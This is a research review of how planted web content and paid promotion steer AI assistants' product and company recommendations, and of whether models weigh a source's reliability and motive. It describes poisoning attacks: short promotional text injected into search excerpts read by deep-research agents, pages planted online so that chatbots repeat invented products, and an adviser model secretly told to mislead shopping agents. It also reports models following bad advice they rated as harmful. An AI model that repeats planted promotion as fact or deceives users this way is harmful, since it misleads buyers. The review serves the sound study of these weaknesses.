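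| Narrow | 82% | 46 to 63% | 29 to 45% |
| Broad | 48% | 24 to 35% | 14 to 25% |

The models often recommended a company that an article had only mentioned neutrally. If commercial assistants do the same, a publisher could promote a client without writing anything that looks like an advertisement.

But the rates are probably much higher than a publisher would get on the real web. Kriplani and Wang excluded product lists, comparison pages and articles with many brand names from their collection, so a model may have found few names to suggest besides the invented one. A real search for a shopping question would return many pages full of established brands. The experiment also assumes that the search engine has indexed the article, and the search used in the experiment ignores a site's reputation.

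### Adding a comment to a popular thread

A publisher can also add text to a page that assistants already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), using deep-research agents, which run many searches on one question and write a report with sources. They asked three open-source agents (Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions in 11 topic groups. In most groups, the agents kept returning to the same few Reddit threads, videos or forum posts, however the question was worded.

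The researchers intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and edited the short excerpt from one such page, adding about 13 words that promoted something invented. They did not post anything online.

| Agent | Received the altered excerpt | Named the invented entity | Named it, among runs that received the excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
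| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

In one example, the added sentence recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin, Texas. Co-STORM's report then listed it among real restaurants as "highly recommended".

The altered text influenced the agents more on some topics than on others. When they received the altered text about alternatives to a roadside-assistance club, Co-STORM named the invented service in 67 percent of reports and STORM in all of them. For cryptocurrency investments, the figures were 30 percent and zero. The researchers suspect that models respond more cautiously to an unknown cryptocurrency. But each topic had only about 16 questions, so the differences are rough estimates.

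The experiment doesn't test whether a moderator would delete the comment or whether a search engine would include it in the excerpt. The excerpt may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In another version, the agents received whole Reddit threads with the promotional text at the end. That text made up at most 4 percent of what they retrieved, but the agents still named the invented entity in their reports in 30 to 53 percent of the runs where they received it.

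All three open-source agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model by late 2026, and commercial agents may behave differently. Gemini's deep-research agent took 12 percent of its citations from user-generated pages, while OpenAI's took only three of 748.

The researchers later ran 460 questions about poorly tested supplements through Co-STORM, after moderators of supplement forums reported real attempts of this kind. A nonexistent compound appeared in 10 percent of Co-STORM's reports.

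### Planting pages on the live web

On the live web, a page has to get through every stage by itself. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes spending 20 minutes on an article for a personal website. The article ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with Germain first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the ranking, but Claude did not. Some answers included a caveat that it might be a joke, so Germain added a line to the article denying this. The assistants then seemed to treat the ranking more seriously for a while.

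This shows that a single page can get through all the stages in a day. But the answer to this question was very easy to influence. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* pointed out that Google's data show little or no search interest in the topic. It was also unlikely that any other page ranked journalists by their hot-dog eating.

For a consumer-rights broadcast on 15 March 2026, Chinese television reporters ran a test in a far more competitive field, smart wristbands. They made up a product called the Apollo-9, which supposedly had quantum-entanglement sensors and a needle-free blood-sugar monitor. According to China Daily, they used a GEO tool called Liqing to publish more than a dozen promotional articles. TechRepublic's *China Probe* reports that two chatbots, which the broadcast did not name, then ranked the Apollo-9 among their top choices when asked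 to recommend smart health bracelets.

China Daily reports that the models began recommending the wristband within hours, whereas Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that it took days. Both may be right, since China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes one chatbot recommending it within hours and several platforms doing so three days later. None of these accounts gives the number of attempts. Television producers have good reason to show the attempts that worked, so we can't tell from the broadcast how often such a campaign succeeds.

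In 2025, Ahrefs set up a website for Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights, and asked eight AI products 56 questions. It then published an official FAQ on the site and three false stories about Xarumei elsewhere, and asked the same questions again. Gemini and Google's AI Mode had often refused to treat Xarumei as real in the first round, but in the second they described its founder and its workshop in Portland. Models such as Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37 to 39 percent of their answers, while the two ChatGPT models did so in less than 7 percent.

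The most successful of the three accounts was a supposed investigation on the blogging site Medium. It debunked some of the other false claims, then added its own. Five of the eight products relied on it over the company's official page. The "Scam or Legit?" review from earlier similarly raises a suspicion and then settles it. If this approach works on models, such reviews may be more persuasive than open praise, but one article about paperweights is weak evidence for that.

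Roger Montti, in Search Engine Journal (2025), objected that an invented brand has no reputation, so its official website is no more authoritative than the three other sites. This is a fair criticism of Ahrefs' conclusion that models prefer detailed lies to the truth, because a model had no way to tell which of the four unknown websites was truthful. Many of the questions also contained false premises, such as a celebrity endorsement that never happened, and the planted accounts were mostly invented. The test therefore measured how readily models accept false claims more than how much they trust a company.

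### Ten assistants over a week

The most thorough live test is by Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. In April 2026, they published 27 articles on nine public platforms about three topics: an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on an already widely discussed subject. Each article contained phrases or numbers that existed nowhere else, so the researchers could recognize them in later answers. They then questioned ten assistants every day for a week.

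| Topic | Assistants that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages in the table exclude assistants that never cited an article and count the others only from the day they first cited one, so they are much higher than the rates over the whole week. If the 1,004 answers were spread evenly over the three topics, about 39 percent of all answers about the concept cited an article, compared with 9 percent for the product and 5 percent for the opinion.

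Once an assistant had found the product articles, it cited them in more than a third of its answers but repeated their planted details in only one in twenty. Repetition of these details is an imperfect measure of influence, because an answer could recommend the product without including any of them.

The method also works for topics that aren't abstract concepts. The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including products, places and food, and published only three posts about each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one assistant's answers. Six were cited by five or fewer assistants, and the most successful one by eight. Of all 2,100 answers, 32 percent cited a post and 29 percent repeated a planted detail.

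The choice of website mattered a great deal. In all five matched comparisons, an article on a site that assistants had often cited showed up before a similar article on a site they had rarely or never cited. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog brought no citations within a week. Germain's single article did better within a day, perhaps because a BBC reporter's established website has advantages over a new blog.

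More articles brought more citations, but not in proportion, with one article leading to 24 citations and 20 articles leading to 128. Liu and colleagues used a different invented topic for each number of articles, so the topics may explain some of the increase. Tang and colleagues found no such increase among the paying clients of the Chinese network, but they counted how often answers named a client, while Liu and colleagues counted citations.

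Liu and colleagues also tested removal by deleting all the articles after 11 days. Citations fell but did not stop. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, still cited deleted articles during the last four days of the test. An investigator who removes a page and asks again the next day may therefore get an answer based on a saved copy and wrongly conclude that the page had no effect.

Finally, the researchers paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented medical imaging technique. The vendor published 13 posts within half an hour, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its planted terms. Unlike the purchase by Tang and colleagues, this one documents every step from payment to answer, but it covers only one vendor, one topic and one assistant.

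### Cited but not recommended

The live tests used invented subjects, and real companies seem to find it harder to change the answer with promotional pages. In a study by Lily Ray, an SEO consultant, when Google's AI Overviews cited a list in which the publisher ranked itself, they left the publisher out of the answer 69 percent of the time. The study covered 100 questions such as "best help desk software" on three dates between April and June 2026.

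Ray told Germain in February that AI chatbots were much easier to trick than Google had been two or three years earlier. Ray now believes that Google has changed how it treats lists in which companies rank themselves. For example, the help desk company Pylon put itself first on a list that included Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout. Google cited the list but recommended the other three.

Ray didn't change any pages, so the 69 percent can't show whether the lists help or hurt. Google recommended the publisher in the other 31 percent of cases. If it would have recommended 10 percent of these companies without their lists, the lists roughly tripled their chances, but if it would have recommended 40 percent, the lists hurt them. Zendesk and Freshdesk are market leaders that many other pages recommend, so they might well have appeared without Pylon's help. Ray's data also starts in April, so there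 is no earlier period to compare with, and the supposed change at Google is a guess.

Ray's comparison of the companies is more informative. In the categories Ray checked, the recommended companies usually had far more links from other sites and far more mentions in AI answers than the publishers Google did not recommend. Exceptions included Paylocity, a well-linked maker of HR software that Google cited but did not recommend. Still, the pattern suggests that a company's praise for itself does little to get it recommended when many other sites have written about its competitors.

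### Do planted pages win only in data voids?

This pattern would make sense if planted pages succeed mainly in data voids, where hardly any better text exists. Google gave this explanation in 2024 for why AI Overviews had told people to eat rocks, as MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reported. Almost nobody had written seriously about the question, so AI Overviews drew its answer from a joke. In 2025, Alyukov and colleagues similarly argued in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that a shortage of reliable text was a likelier reason for chatbots citing Kremlin-linked websites than deliberate flooding of the web.

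The explanation makes different predictions for different companies.

| Question | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About a new or invented company by name | Planted pages often win | Mostly agrees: five of eight AI products repeated false claims about Xarumei |
| For the best product in a crowded category | Planted pages rarely win | Mixed: Google left out most publishers of self-ranking lists, but chatbots recommended the Apollo-9 |
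| About a small company by name | Planted pages win if few others have written about it | No direct test |
| About a well-known company by name | Planted pages change almost nothing | No direct test |

Liu and colleagues offer the best support for the first row because they checked for a data void before publishing anything, and found that none of the ten assistants could say anything specific about the invented topics. Without such a check, the explanation is circular, since anyone can call a question a data void after a planted page has changed the answer. Answers on their opinion topic, which already had plenty of coverage, were much harder to influence. But the topics also differed in other ways, such as the type of question, and the researchers do not attribute the result to any single cause.

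The explanation doesn't easily account for the second row. Many pages discuss fitness trackers or restaurants near Austin, yet invented ones still got into the answers. In Fractl's experiment, too, most models recommended an invented company even though the other five search results described real competitors. One likely reason is that a list has room for several names, so a planted page can add one without contradicting other pages.

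Competition may protect an answer mostly by keeping the planted page out of the search results. The single-mention experiment fits this idea. When Kriplani and Wang moved from narrow to broad questions, the share of searches that retrieved the mention fell from 82 to 48 percent. But when GPT-5-mini did retrieve the mention, it named the brand nearly as often for broad questions (67 percent of the time) as for narrow ones (76 percent). Ray's data suggest otherwise, because Google had found the self-ranking lists and still did not recommend most of their publishers. Google's AI Overviews may be more careful than the models in these experiments.

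For a buyer who wants to know whether a particular company is honest, the last two rows matter most. A small investment firm may have only a website and a few affiliate reviews, so there is almost as little written about it as about an invented brand. If the explanation is right, paid praise would work well for such a firm, whereas a planted page about Nike would have to compete with thousands of others. Podqi found that risky links came up about twice as often for small brands as for well-known ones, which fits this prediction, although fake shops are a different problem from paid praise.

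An investigator can test the effect of promotional pages by intercepting a model's search results, as Zhang and colleagues did. This avoids publishing false praise of a real investment firm, which would be wrong. The investigator would ask a model to rate a company's trustworthiness from 0 to 100 and vary how many independent pages the model receives. Half of the runs would also include a promotional page, and the other half a neutral page with the same facts. This would measure skew directly, whereas the tests above counted citations, names and repeated claims. If data voids explain the results, the ratings might look like these invented ones.

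| Independent pages | Rating with the neutral page | Rating with the promotional page | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 70 | +25 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 10 | 52 | 54 | +2 |

If the skew stayed near 25 in every row, the explanation would be wrong, and the model's answers would reflect the praise regardless of the other text it had processed.

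## Testing whether the model allows for a source's motive

Paid praise can raise a model's rating of a company without misleading the model, because praise is some evidence of quality if the publisher would have kept quiet about a bad company. A model errs when its rating changes more than the praise justifies. Source weighting is how much a model's judgment changes depending on who makes a claim. To measure it, an investigator gives a model the same claim from different sources and compares its judgments with those a sound reader would reach.

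### What ten favorable reviews are worth

Suppose half the firms in an industry are sound, so the odds that any one is sound are 1 to 1. An honest reviewer praises 80 percent of the sound firms and 20 percent of the unsound ones. This reviewer's praise is four times as likely for a sound firm as for an unsound one, so it multiplies the odds by 4. An affiliate praises 95 percent of the sound firms and 90 percent of the unsound ones, so an affiliate's praise multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

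A reader now finds ten pages that praise the same firm.

| What the reader takes the ten pages to be | Odds that the firm is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent honest reviews | 4¹⁰, or about 1,050,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| One honest review and nine copies of it | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Ten independent affiliate reviews | (0.95/0.90)¹⁰, or about 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| Ten affiliate pages from one payer | about 1.06 to 1 | 51% |

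If one payer wrote all ten pages, a reader who assumes the reviews are independent and honest becomes almost certain that the firm is good, when the probability should be only slightly above 50%. Correcting either assumption alone would make the reader's estimate much more accurate.

These invented numbers assume that affiliates praise almost any firm. If they praised only 60 percent of unsound firms, praise from ten independent affiliates would justify 99 percent confidence that a firm is sound, but ten pages from one payer would justify only 61 percent. Finding out who paid for the pages is therefore useful even when affiliates have some standards.

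A sensible reader wouldn't ignore affiliates, either. The affiliate in the example criticizes 5 percent of sound firms and 10 percent of unsound ones, so its criticism halves the odds that a firm is sound. Its criticism is therefore much more informative than its praise, unless the affiliate is selling a rival product.

### Reliable sources and popular sources

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of source weighting in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models questions with numeric answers, such as what percentage of Americans saw God as a judge in 1973. After each answer, they told the model that a particular news site gave another figure, and asked it to answer again. The site's figure was either the true one or a third, half, double or triple of it. The 132 sites ranged from obscure to popular, and from unreliable to reliable on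 a score that combines several existing ratings. The experiment took about 670,000 trials.

The researchers define source discernment as the correlation between how far a model moves its answer and how reliable the source is. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores reliability scores 0. The 13 models scored between 0.019 and 0.06.

When two sites made the same claim, the models moved further for the more reliable one only 51 or 52 percent of the time. This measure counts a tie as half, and the models left their answers unchanged in about 48 percent of trials, which pulls the result toward 50 percent. But even if half of all comparisons were ties, a result of 52 percent would mean that the models moved further for the more reliable site in only 54 percent of the rest.

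Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, but both correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). The researchers suspect that models learn to use popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness.

A model could score this badly because it judges the reliability of sources poorly, or because it judges reliability well but doesn't use those judgments when it revises its answers. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each source's reliability from 0 to 1 before reconsidering their answers, and told them to change their answers more for reliable sources. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside scores, so they were moderately accurate. The changes in their answers had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings, so both failures are substantial. Rating the source first raised source discernment to 0.089, which is about three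 times the usual score but still very low.

Larger and newer models were better at judging whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources. GPT-5 had the best score of the 13 models for judging claims (0.22) but a typical score for weighing sources (0.032). To test whether models discounted the source because they had only the user's word for what it said, the researchers told two smaller models that the claim came from a web search. This made no clear difference.

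These results don't transfer directly to company reviews. A site's record on news differs from an affiliate's motive for praising a product, and the newest model tested, GPT-5, was old by late 2026. Numeric facts also give a model some protection. When GPT-5 already had the right number, it kept it 92 percent of the time after seeing a wrong one. A model with no information about an obscure firm lacks that protection because it has no earlier answer to keep.

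### When a second copy counts as a second witness

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the facts and the sources so that models could not rely on prior knowledge. They gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, company or other subject. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose an answer. The researchers first measured how likely the model was to choose each answer with no sources named. They then attributed the tables to different sources and measured how much the probabilities changed.

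The models had quite consistent preferences. They generally favored a government agency over a newspaper, and both over a private individual or a social media user. Eleven of the 13 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 favored a table with a named source over one labeled as having no source. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

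These preferences were easy to overturn. The researchers paired one table from a government agency, the most trusted source, with a competing table from social media, and varied how the social media table appeared.

| How the social media table appeared | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| Twice, under two different accounts | 33.9 points |
| Twice, under the same account | 30.0 points |
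| Once, with both accounts named above it | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, all 13 models came to prefer the social media version. The models responded mostly to the number of copies and hardly at all to the number of sources, which is almost the reverse of what a sound reader would do. A second account that agrees with the first may add some evidence, but repeating the same account adds none. The last row suggests that merging duplicate pages before the model reads them could help.

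Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let repetition sway them. This reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

The Chinese GEO network produces this kind of repetition, since copies of its articles appear on other sites. Three affiliates who rewrite the same sales material are a harder case because their wording differs. The experiment added only a single exact copy and made models choose without reasoning first, so it can't show how a current assistant would treat ten paraphrased reviews. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a newer benchmark built on fictional scenarios, tests the independence of evidence, among other things.

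### Preferences for familiar names

Models also have preferences among real sources. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of articles or product offers that were the same in substance but carried different names, and asked which was better. The larger models in particular had strong preferences, which were similar across developers.

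Some of the preferences were sensible. Models picked the offer from the electronics chain Best Buy 97 percent of the time when the product was an electronic device, but 51 percent of the time when it was a grocery item. They seem to have some idea of what each source is good at, which a single reliability score can't capture.

But a familiar name could also outweigh the content. The researchers took news coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and swapped the outlets' names. The models' choices largely followed the names. An instruction not to favor any source did little to reduce the imbalance and sometimes increased it.

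Khan and colleagues tested whether models learned these preferences from how often a name appears near words of praise. In ten collections of training text, they counted the documents that contain both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts explained the rankings poorly. Fox News had high counts and a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had lower counts and high rankings. The counts include criticism as well as praise, so a high count may just mean that people often accuse an outlet of having no standards. Still, the result agrees with Parikh's finding that mentions are a poor guide to which brands a model recommends. Also in line with Parikh's work, two models built from the same base model but trained differently afterward had markedly different preferences.

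Two studies conflict on whether models favor popular sources. Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 of their models favored sources with more followers or readers. When Khan and colleagues replaced outlets' names with follower counts, some models preferred the larger number and others the smaller. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favor fewer followers when asked about the sources directly, but more followers when it chose between articles. Schuster and colleagues asked which of two facts was right, while Khan and colleagues asked about journalistic standards. A large following may seem more relevant to the first question, but neither study tested whether this explains the conflict.

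The strong preferences in these two studies are compatible with the near-zero scores that Ashkinaze and colleagues report, because a model can prefer some sources strongly without preferring the reliable ones. The setups also differed. In the two studies with strong preferences, the model compared sources side by side and had little else to go on, while Ashkinaze and colleagues named one source at a time and set it against the model's own answer. A question about an unknown firm is closer to the side-by-side comparisons, so the source's name may matter more there.

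### "Sold 50k+ units"

Sellers can claim that a product is popular whether or not it is. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how such a claim affects a model's shopping recommendation. (They are not the group that traced the GEO network.) They gave a model a shopper's request and a short list of products. One product met every requirement, and each of the others missed exactly one. The researchers then added a line such as "Sold 50k+ units" to one of the inferior products.

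The table shows how often each model picked the right product without and with a cue of this kind.

| Cue added to an inferior product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sales | 86.5 → 62.5% | 84.0 → 55.5% | 86.0 → 66.5% | 89.5 → 71.0% |
| A prestigious brand name | 86.5 → 76.5% | 93.5 → 84.5% | 86.0 → 77.5% | 89.5 → 84.0% |
| A sale that ends soon | 86.5 → 84.0% | 72.0 → 72.5% | 86.0 → 68.0% | 89.5 → 90.0% |

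The sales claim caused the largest loss in all four models, between 18.5 and 28.5 points. (The paper prints a loss of 24.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, which doesn't match its before-and-after figures.) Pressure to buy quickly worked only on GPT-4o.

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without any cue should have been about the same in every shopping test, but it ranged from 72 to 94 percent. A difference of a few points for this model therefore means little, though the drop in accuracy from the sales claim is probably too large to be noise.

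High sales can also be evidence that a product is good. If 50,000 people bought it, some of them probably checked it first. But the shopper had specified the requirements, and adding a line about sales didn't make the product meet the one it failed. A careful reader would also consider who supplied the sales figure. It was in the product's listing, and the researchers did not compare it with the same figure from an independent source, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have trusted a seller less than an independent source.

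The ability to reason at length did little to protect models from the sales claim. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was initially more accurate than an ordinary model of the same size (87.5 versus 82.5 percent), but the sales claim lowered the accuracy of both to 66.5 percent.

Such cues seem to matter mainly in close decisions. In a version about hiring, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85 to 73.5 percent when a recommendation from an authority favored a candidate who missed one of three criteria. The cue had no effect when the weaker candidates missed two. A promotional page may therefore do little for a company that the model can recognize as plainly bad. With an unknown firm, the model often has no clear difference in quality to rely on.

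### Recommendations with a commission attached

A source can be well known and well informed and still have a reason to mislead. Psychologists call allowance for such reasons motivational vigilance. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested it against a mathematical model of a rational listener. In that model, the speaker chooses what to say according to a mixture of two rewards:

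*joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward*

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0 for a completely selfish speaker to 1 for a completely altruistic one. The speaker is more likely to make a recommendation when its joint reward is higher. The listener knows this and uses the recommendation to infer how good the product probably is.

The WebinarClonesAI commission can illustrate the formula. Suppose that a $37 product were worthless, so a buyer would lose $37 and the affiliate would gain $18.50. The joint reward from recommending it would be:

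*−37λ + 18.50(1 − λ)*

This is positive when λ is below one third, so an affiliate who gives the buyer's interests less than a third of the weight would tend to recommend the product whether it was good or worthless. A rational listener would learn almost nothing from the recommendation. Without the commission, the same affiliate would have no reason to recommend a worthless product.

Wu and colleagues' simplest experiment tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody intended to share. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made an estimate and then learned another player's number, either as advice or by secretly seeing the player's real answer. Both models moved their estimates less toward the number when it came as advice, and both took account of whether the players were competing. Reasoning step by step made them move further toward the other player's number in every condition,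 even when it came as advice.

The next experiment was closer to affiliate marketing. Someone recommended a financial product, a property or a medical treatment, and the researchers varied how close this person was to the listener and how much the person earned from the recommendation. They asked each model how much it trusted the person, how attractive the payment was, and how good the recommended option seemed. They then calculated how good a rational listener with the same trust would expect the option to be, and correlated this with the model's own rating of the option.

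| Models | Correlation with the rational listener |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| Reasoning models o1 and o3-mini | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| Reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Three small open models | 0.29 to 0.61 |

The large ordinary models clearly could allow for motive. DeepSeek-R1's average was low, but its correlation varied oddly between two situations. It was 0.79 when somebody recommended the product to the model itself and −0.14 when the model was advising a user about the recommendation, as a shopping assistant would.

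But the experiment made the motive hard to miss. Each model judged 16 combinations of person and payment in a single conversation, with little else changing between them. This pattern could have cued a model to treat those differences as important. The score also measures only consistency with the model's own levels of trust, so a model that trusted everyone far too much could still score well.

With real advertisements, the correlation with the rational listener fell sharply, to between −0.01 and 0.19. The researchers took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and had three models rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the channel's benefit from the deal in separate conversations. The correlation was usually lower for long advertisements than for short ones, which suggests that other details led the models to give the motive less weight.

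The low correlation shows that the models' opinions of a channel's honesty and incentives had little to do with their opinions of the product it was selling. It doesn't prove that the models believed the advertisements, because a model that gave every product the same poor rating would also score about zero. All 300 segments were also paid promotions, so the motives probably varied less than in the controlled test, where some people earned nothing. That alone could lower the correlation.

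### Recognizing bad advice and taking it

More recent models have a similar problem when they act on a user's behalf. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues published *Under the Influence* in February 2026 and revised it in October with six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In one task, which used real listings from Facebook Marketplace and Kijiji, a Canadian classifieds site, the model had to choose the best deal from four offers for the same kind of item. One of the offers was a scam that the site had later removed. In some runs, another model, GPT-5, acted as an adviser. The researchers told it which deal was best and secretly instructed it either to help or to mislead.

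Misleading advice lowered the six models' success in this task by an average of 46 points. Across all three tasks (the other two were downloading software and choosing a code change), misleading advice lowered success by 41 points, while helpful advice raised it by 20. Models that did well without an adviser weren't significantly better at resisting a bad one.

The researchers then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Misleading advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. So the models often followed bad advice even though they could usually recognize it when asked. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training models to satisfy users may have made them too trusting of others as well, but they did not test this.

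An affiliate page is probably less dangerous than this adviser, which knew the right answer and wrote new arguments for each decision. The models' instructions also mentioned the adviser, which may have made it seem legitimate. The shopping task had only ten sets of listings. The models never learned who would profit from their choice, so the experiment tested whether they checked the advice, not whether they worked out the adviser's motive.

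### Do models consider motive without a reminder?

Several of these studies compared models with and without a short reminder to be careful.

| Measure | No reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with source reliability (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | about 0.03 | 0.089 |
| Correlation with the rational listener on real advertisements (Wu and colleagues) | −0.01 to 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
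| GPT-4o's accuracy lost to a high-sales claim (Tang, Zhang and colleagues) | 19.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Shopping success lost to misleading advice (Robinson and colleagues) | 46 points | 21 points |

Wu and colleagues' reminder was one sentence asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives. It led to a statistically significant improvement in eight of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The reminder would have changed nothing if the models already took full account of motive. The best reading of the evidence is that many models can reason about motive but often don't unless prompted to.

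The reminder may work better if it tells the model what to look at rather than what fault to avoid. Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to be biased did not help. But when they had GPT-4.1 Nano choose among Amazon sellers and told it to focus on price, it picked the cheapest in 70 percent of cases, up from 48 percent.

A reminder can also make a model distrust good information. When Robinson and colleagues warned models that advice may be "helpful or manipulative", success fell by an average of 16 points in cases where the advice was good. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that telling models to check whether a source's numbers were consistent lowered some models' trust in valid figures as well as impossible ones.

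Robinson and colleagues built a more elaborate safeguard that keeps a running score of how much to trust the adviser. The model chooses an action without seeing the advice, and separately rates the advised action. The safeguard uses that rating to update the score, and follows the adviser only if the score exceeds the model's own usual success rate. In the shopping task, this recovered 45 of the 46 points lost to misleading advice.

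The arithmetic suggests that it did so mostly by ignoring the adviser. Trust starts at 0.5, and after one piece of advice with a positive rating *v*, the researchers' formulas reduce to:

*new trust = 0.5 + 0.25v²*

The average rating for good advice, 0.54, gives a trust of only 0.57. If the model usually succeeds 70 percent of the time, it will overrule its own choice only when *v* is above about 0.89, when it is already nearly sure that the advice is right. This fits the results across all tasks, where the safeguard removed 17 of the 20 points that good advice had added. A shopper protected this way would avoid being misled by paid reviews but would also learn little from honest ones.

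An assistant can bring up motive on its own, as Google AI Overviews did with the Chinese bicycle brand, but a single answer doesn't show how often this happens.

None of these experiments tested affiliate reviews while varying only the commission. An investigator could do that with one favorable review of an invented firm, attributing it in some runs to a consumer organization and in others to an affiliate site with a commission notice. The model would see the review either alone or with nine paraphrases. The investigator would then ask how likely the firm is to be sound, without mentioning motive, and ask in a separate conversation who profits from the page. If the model identified the commission but rated the firm the same under both labels, that would suggest it can recognize the source's motive but doesn't use that knowledge when judging the firm.

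The test could also include each reviewer's record. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) similarly gives fictional informants an accuracy record that the model can read. Suppose the model is told that half of all firms are sound, and that a site praised 95 of 100 sound firms and 90 of 100 unsound ones. After one favorable review from that site, the probability that the firm is sound is 51 percent. With the honest reviewer's record, it is 80 percent. A model that answers 80 percent in both cases is ignoring motive, while one that answers 51 percent in both gives the honest review too little weight.

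## Detecting text written for a commercial incentive

A person or model has to identify which publishers have a commercial motive before allowing for it. Investigators can check ownership and payments by hand for a few dozen cited pages but not for a web crawl, so they use automatic detectors. Many of these detectors do not distinguish between three properties of a page.

| Property | What would establish it | A page with only this property |
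|---|---|---|
| Paid | A contract or a commission | A sponsored article that gives a product's correct price and size in neutral words |
| Promotional in tone | The wording | A delighted customer's accurate blog post |
| False | Checking the claims | The joke behind Google's advice to eat rocks |

Payment is the most important feature to detect in text written for a commercial incentive, but it is the least evident from the wording. A detector that uses only the text therefore tends to measure tone instead.

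A detector's precision is the share of flagged pages that are paid, and its recall is the share of paid pages that it flags. Some studies combine the two into an F1 score, which reaches 100 percent only if both are perfect.

### Links, labels and disclosures

The best evidence of a commercial incentive is a sign that the publisher left on the page, such as an affiliate link. Amazon's affiliate links contain "tag=" followed by the affiliate's identifier. Bevendorff and colleagues checked every link on a page against patterns like this for nine affiliate networks, including ClickBank. Such patterns miss affiliate links hidden behind another address. The researchers expanded links from four shortening services before matching them, but links from other services could still be missed.

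The link patterns used in earlier studies miss most affiliate links on YouTube. In *Turning Trust to Transactions*, Sun, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) collected 4.1 million links from 2 million videos. Their program clicked on links in a real browser and recorded every redirect on the way to the final page. A classifier trained on these chains of redirects had an F1 score of 93 to 96 percent, compared with 19 to 23 percent for the earlier patterns. It also did well on domains absent from its training data. But its affiliate examples were links that the researchers' own patterns had recognized, so it may do worse on links that no pattern catches.

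If patterns also miss many links on ordinary web pages, affiliate pages are even more common in search results than Bevendorff and colleagues found. The error is probably smaller on web pages, because video descriptions seem more likely to use shortened links.

An affiliate link shows that the publisher has a financial interest, but not that this interest changed the review. Even Wirecutter, which tests products, earns commissions. A placement may contain no affiliate link, because the client has already paid for it.

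Publishers can mark a link as "sponsored" in the page's code, which programs can read but readers don't see. YouTube adds a visible "Earns commission" label to products that creators tag with its shopping tool. Sun and colleagues found that the share of videos with clear disclosures was about 45 percentage points higher in this shopping program than among other affiliate videos. Whether content is labeled may therefore depend as much on the platform's tools as on the publisher's honesty.

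Programs can recognize disclosure sentences fairly easily. A list of keywords such as "sponsored" reached an F1 score of 86 percent on YouTube descriptions, and a trained classifier reached 97 percent. Missing disclosures are the larger problem, since 54 percent of the English-language affiliate videos had none in writing. Some of their creators may have disclosed the commission aloud, which the study did not check. An older study by Mathur and colleagues (2018), cited in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026), found disclosures on only about 10 percent of affiliate content on YouTube and Pinterest.

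Disclosures can also identify advertorials, which are advertisements written to look like news articles. For *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues followed advertisements on 450 news websites to their landing pages. Their detector looks for any of 103 disclaimer phrases in seven languages, or for typical page elements such as an imitation Facebook comment section. It flags a page with either of these only if security services also consider the page's domain risky.

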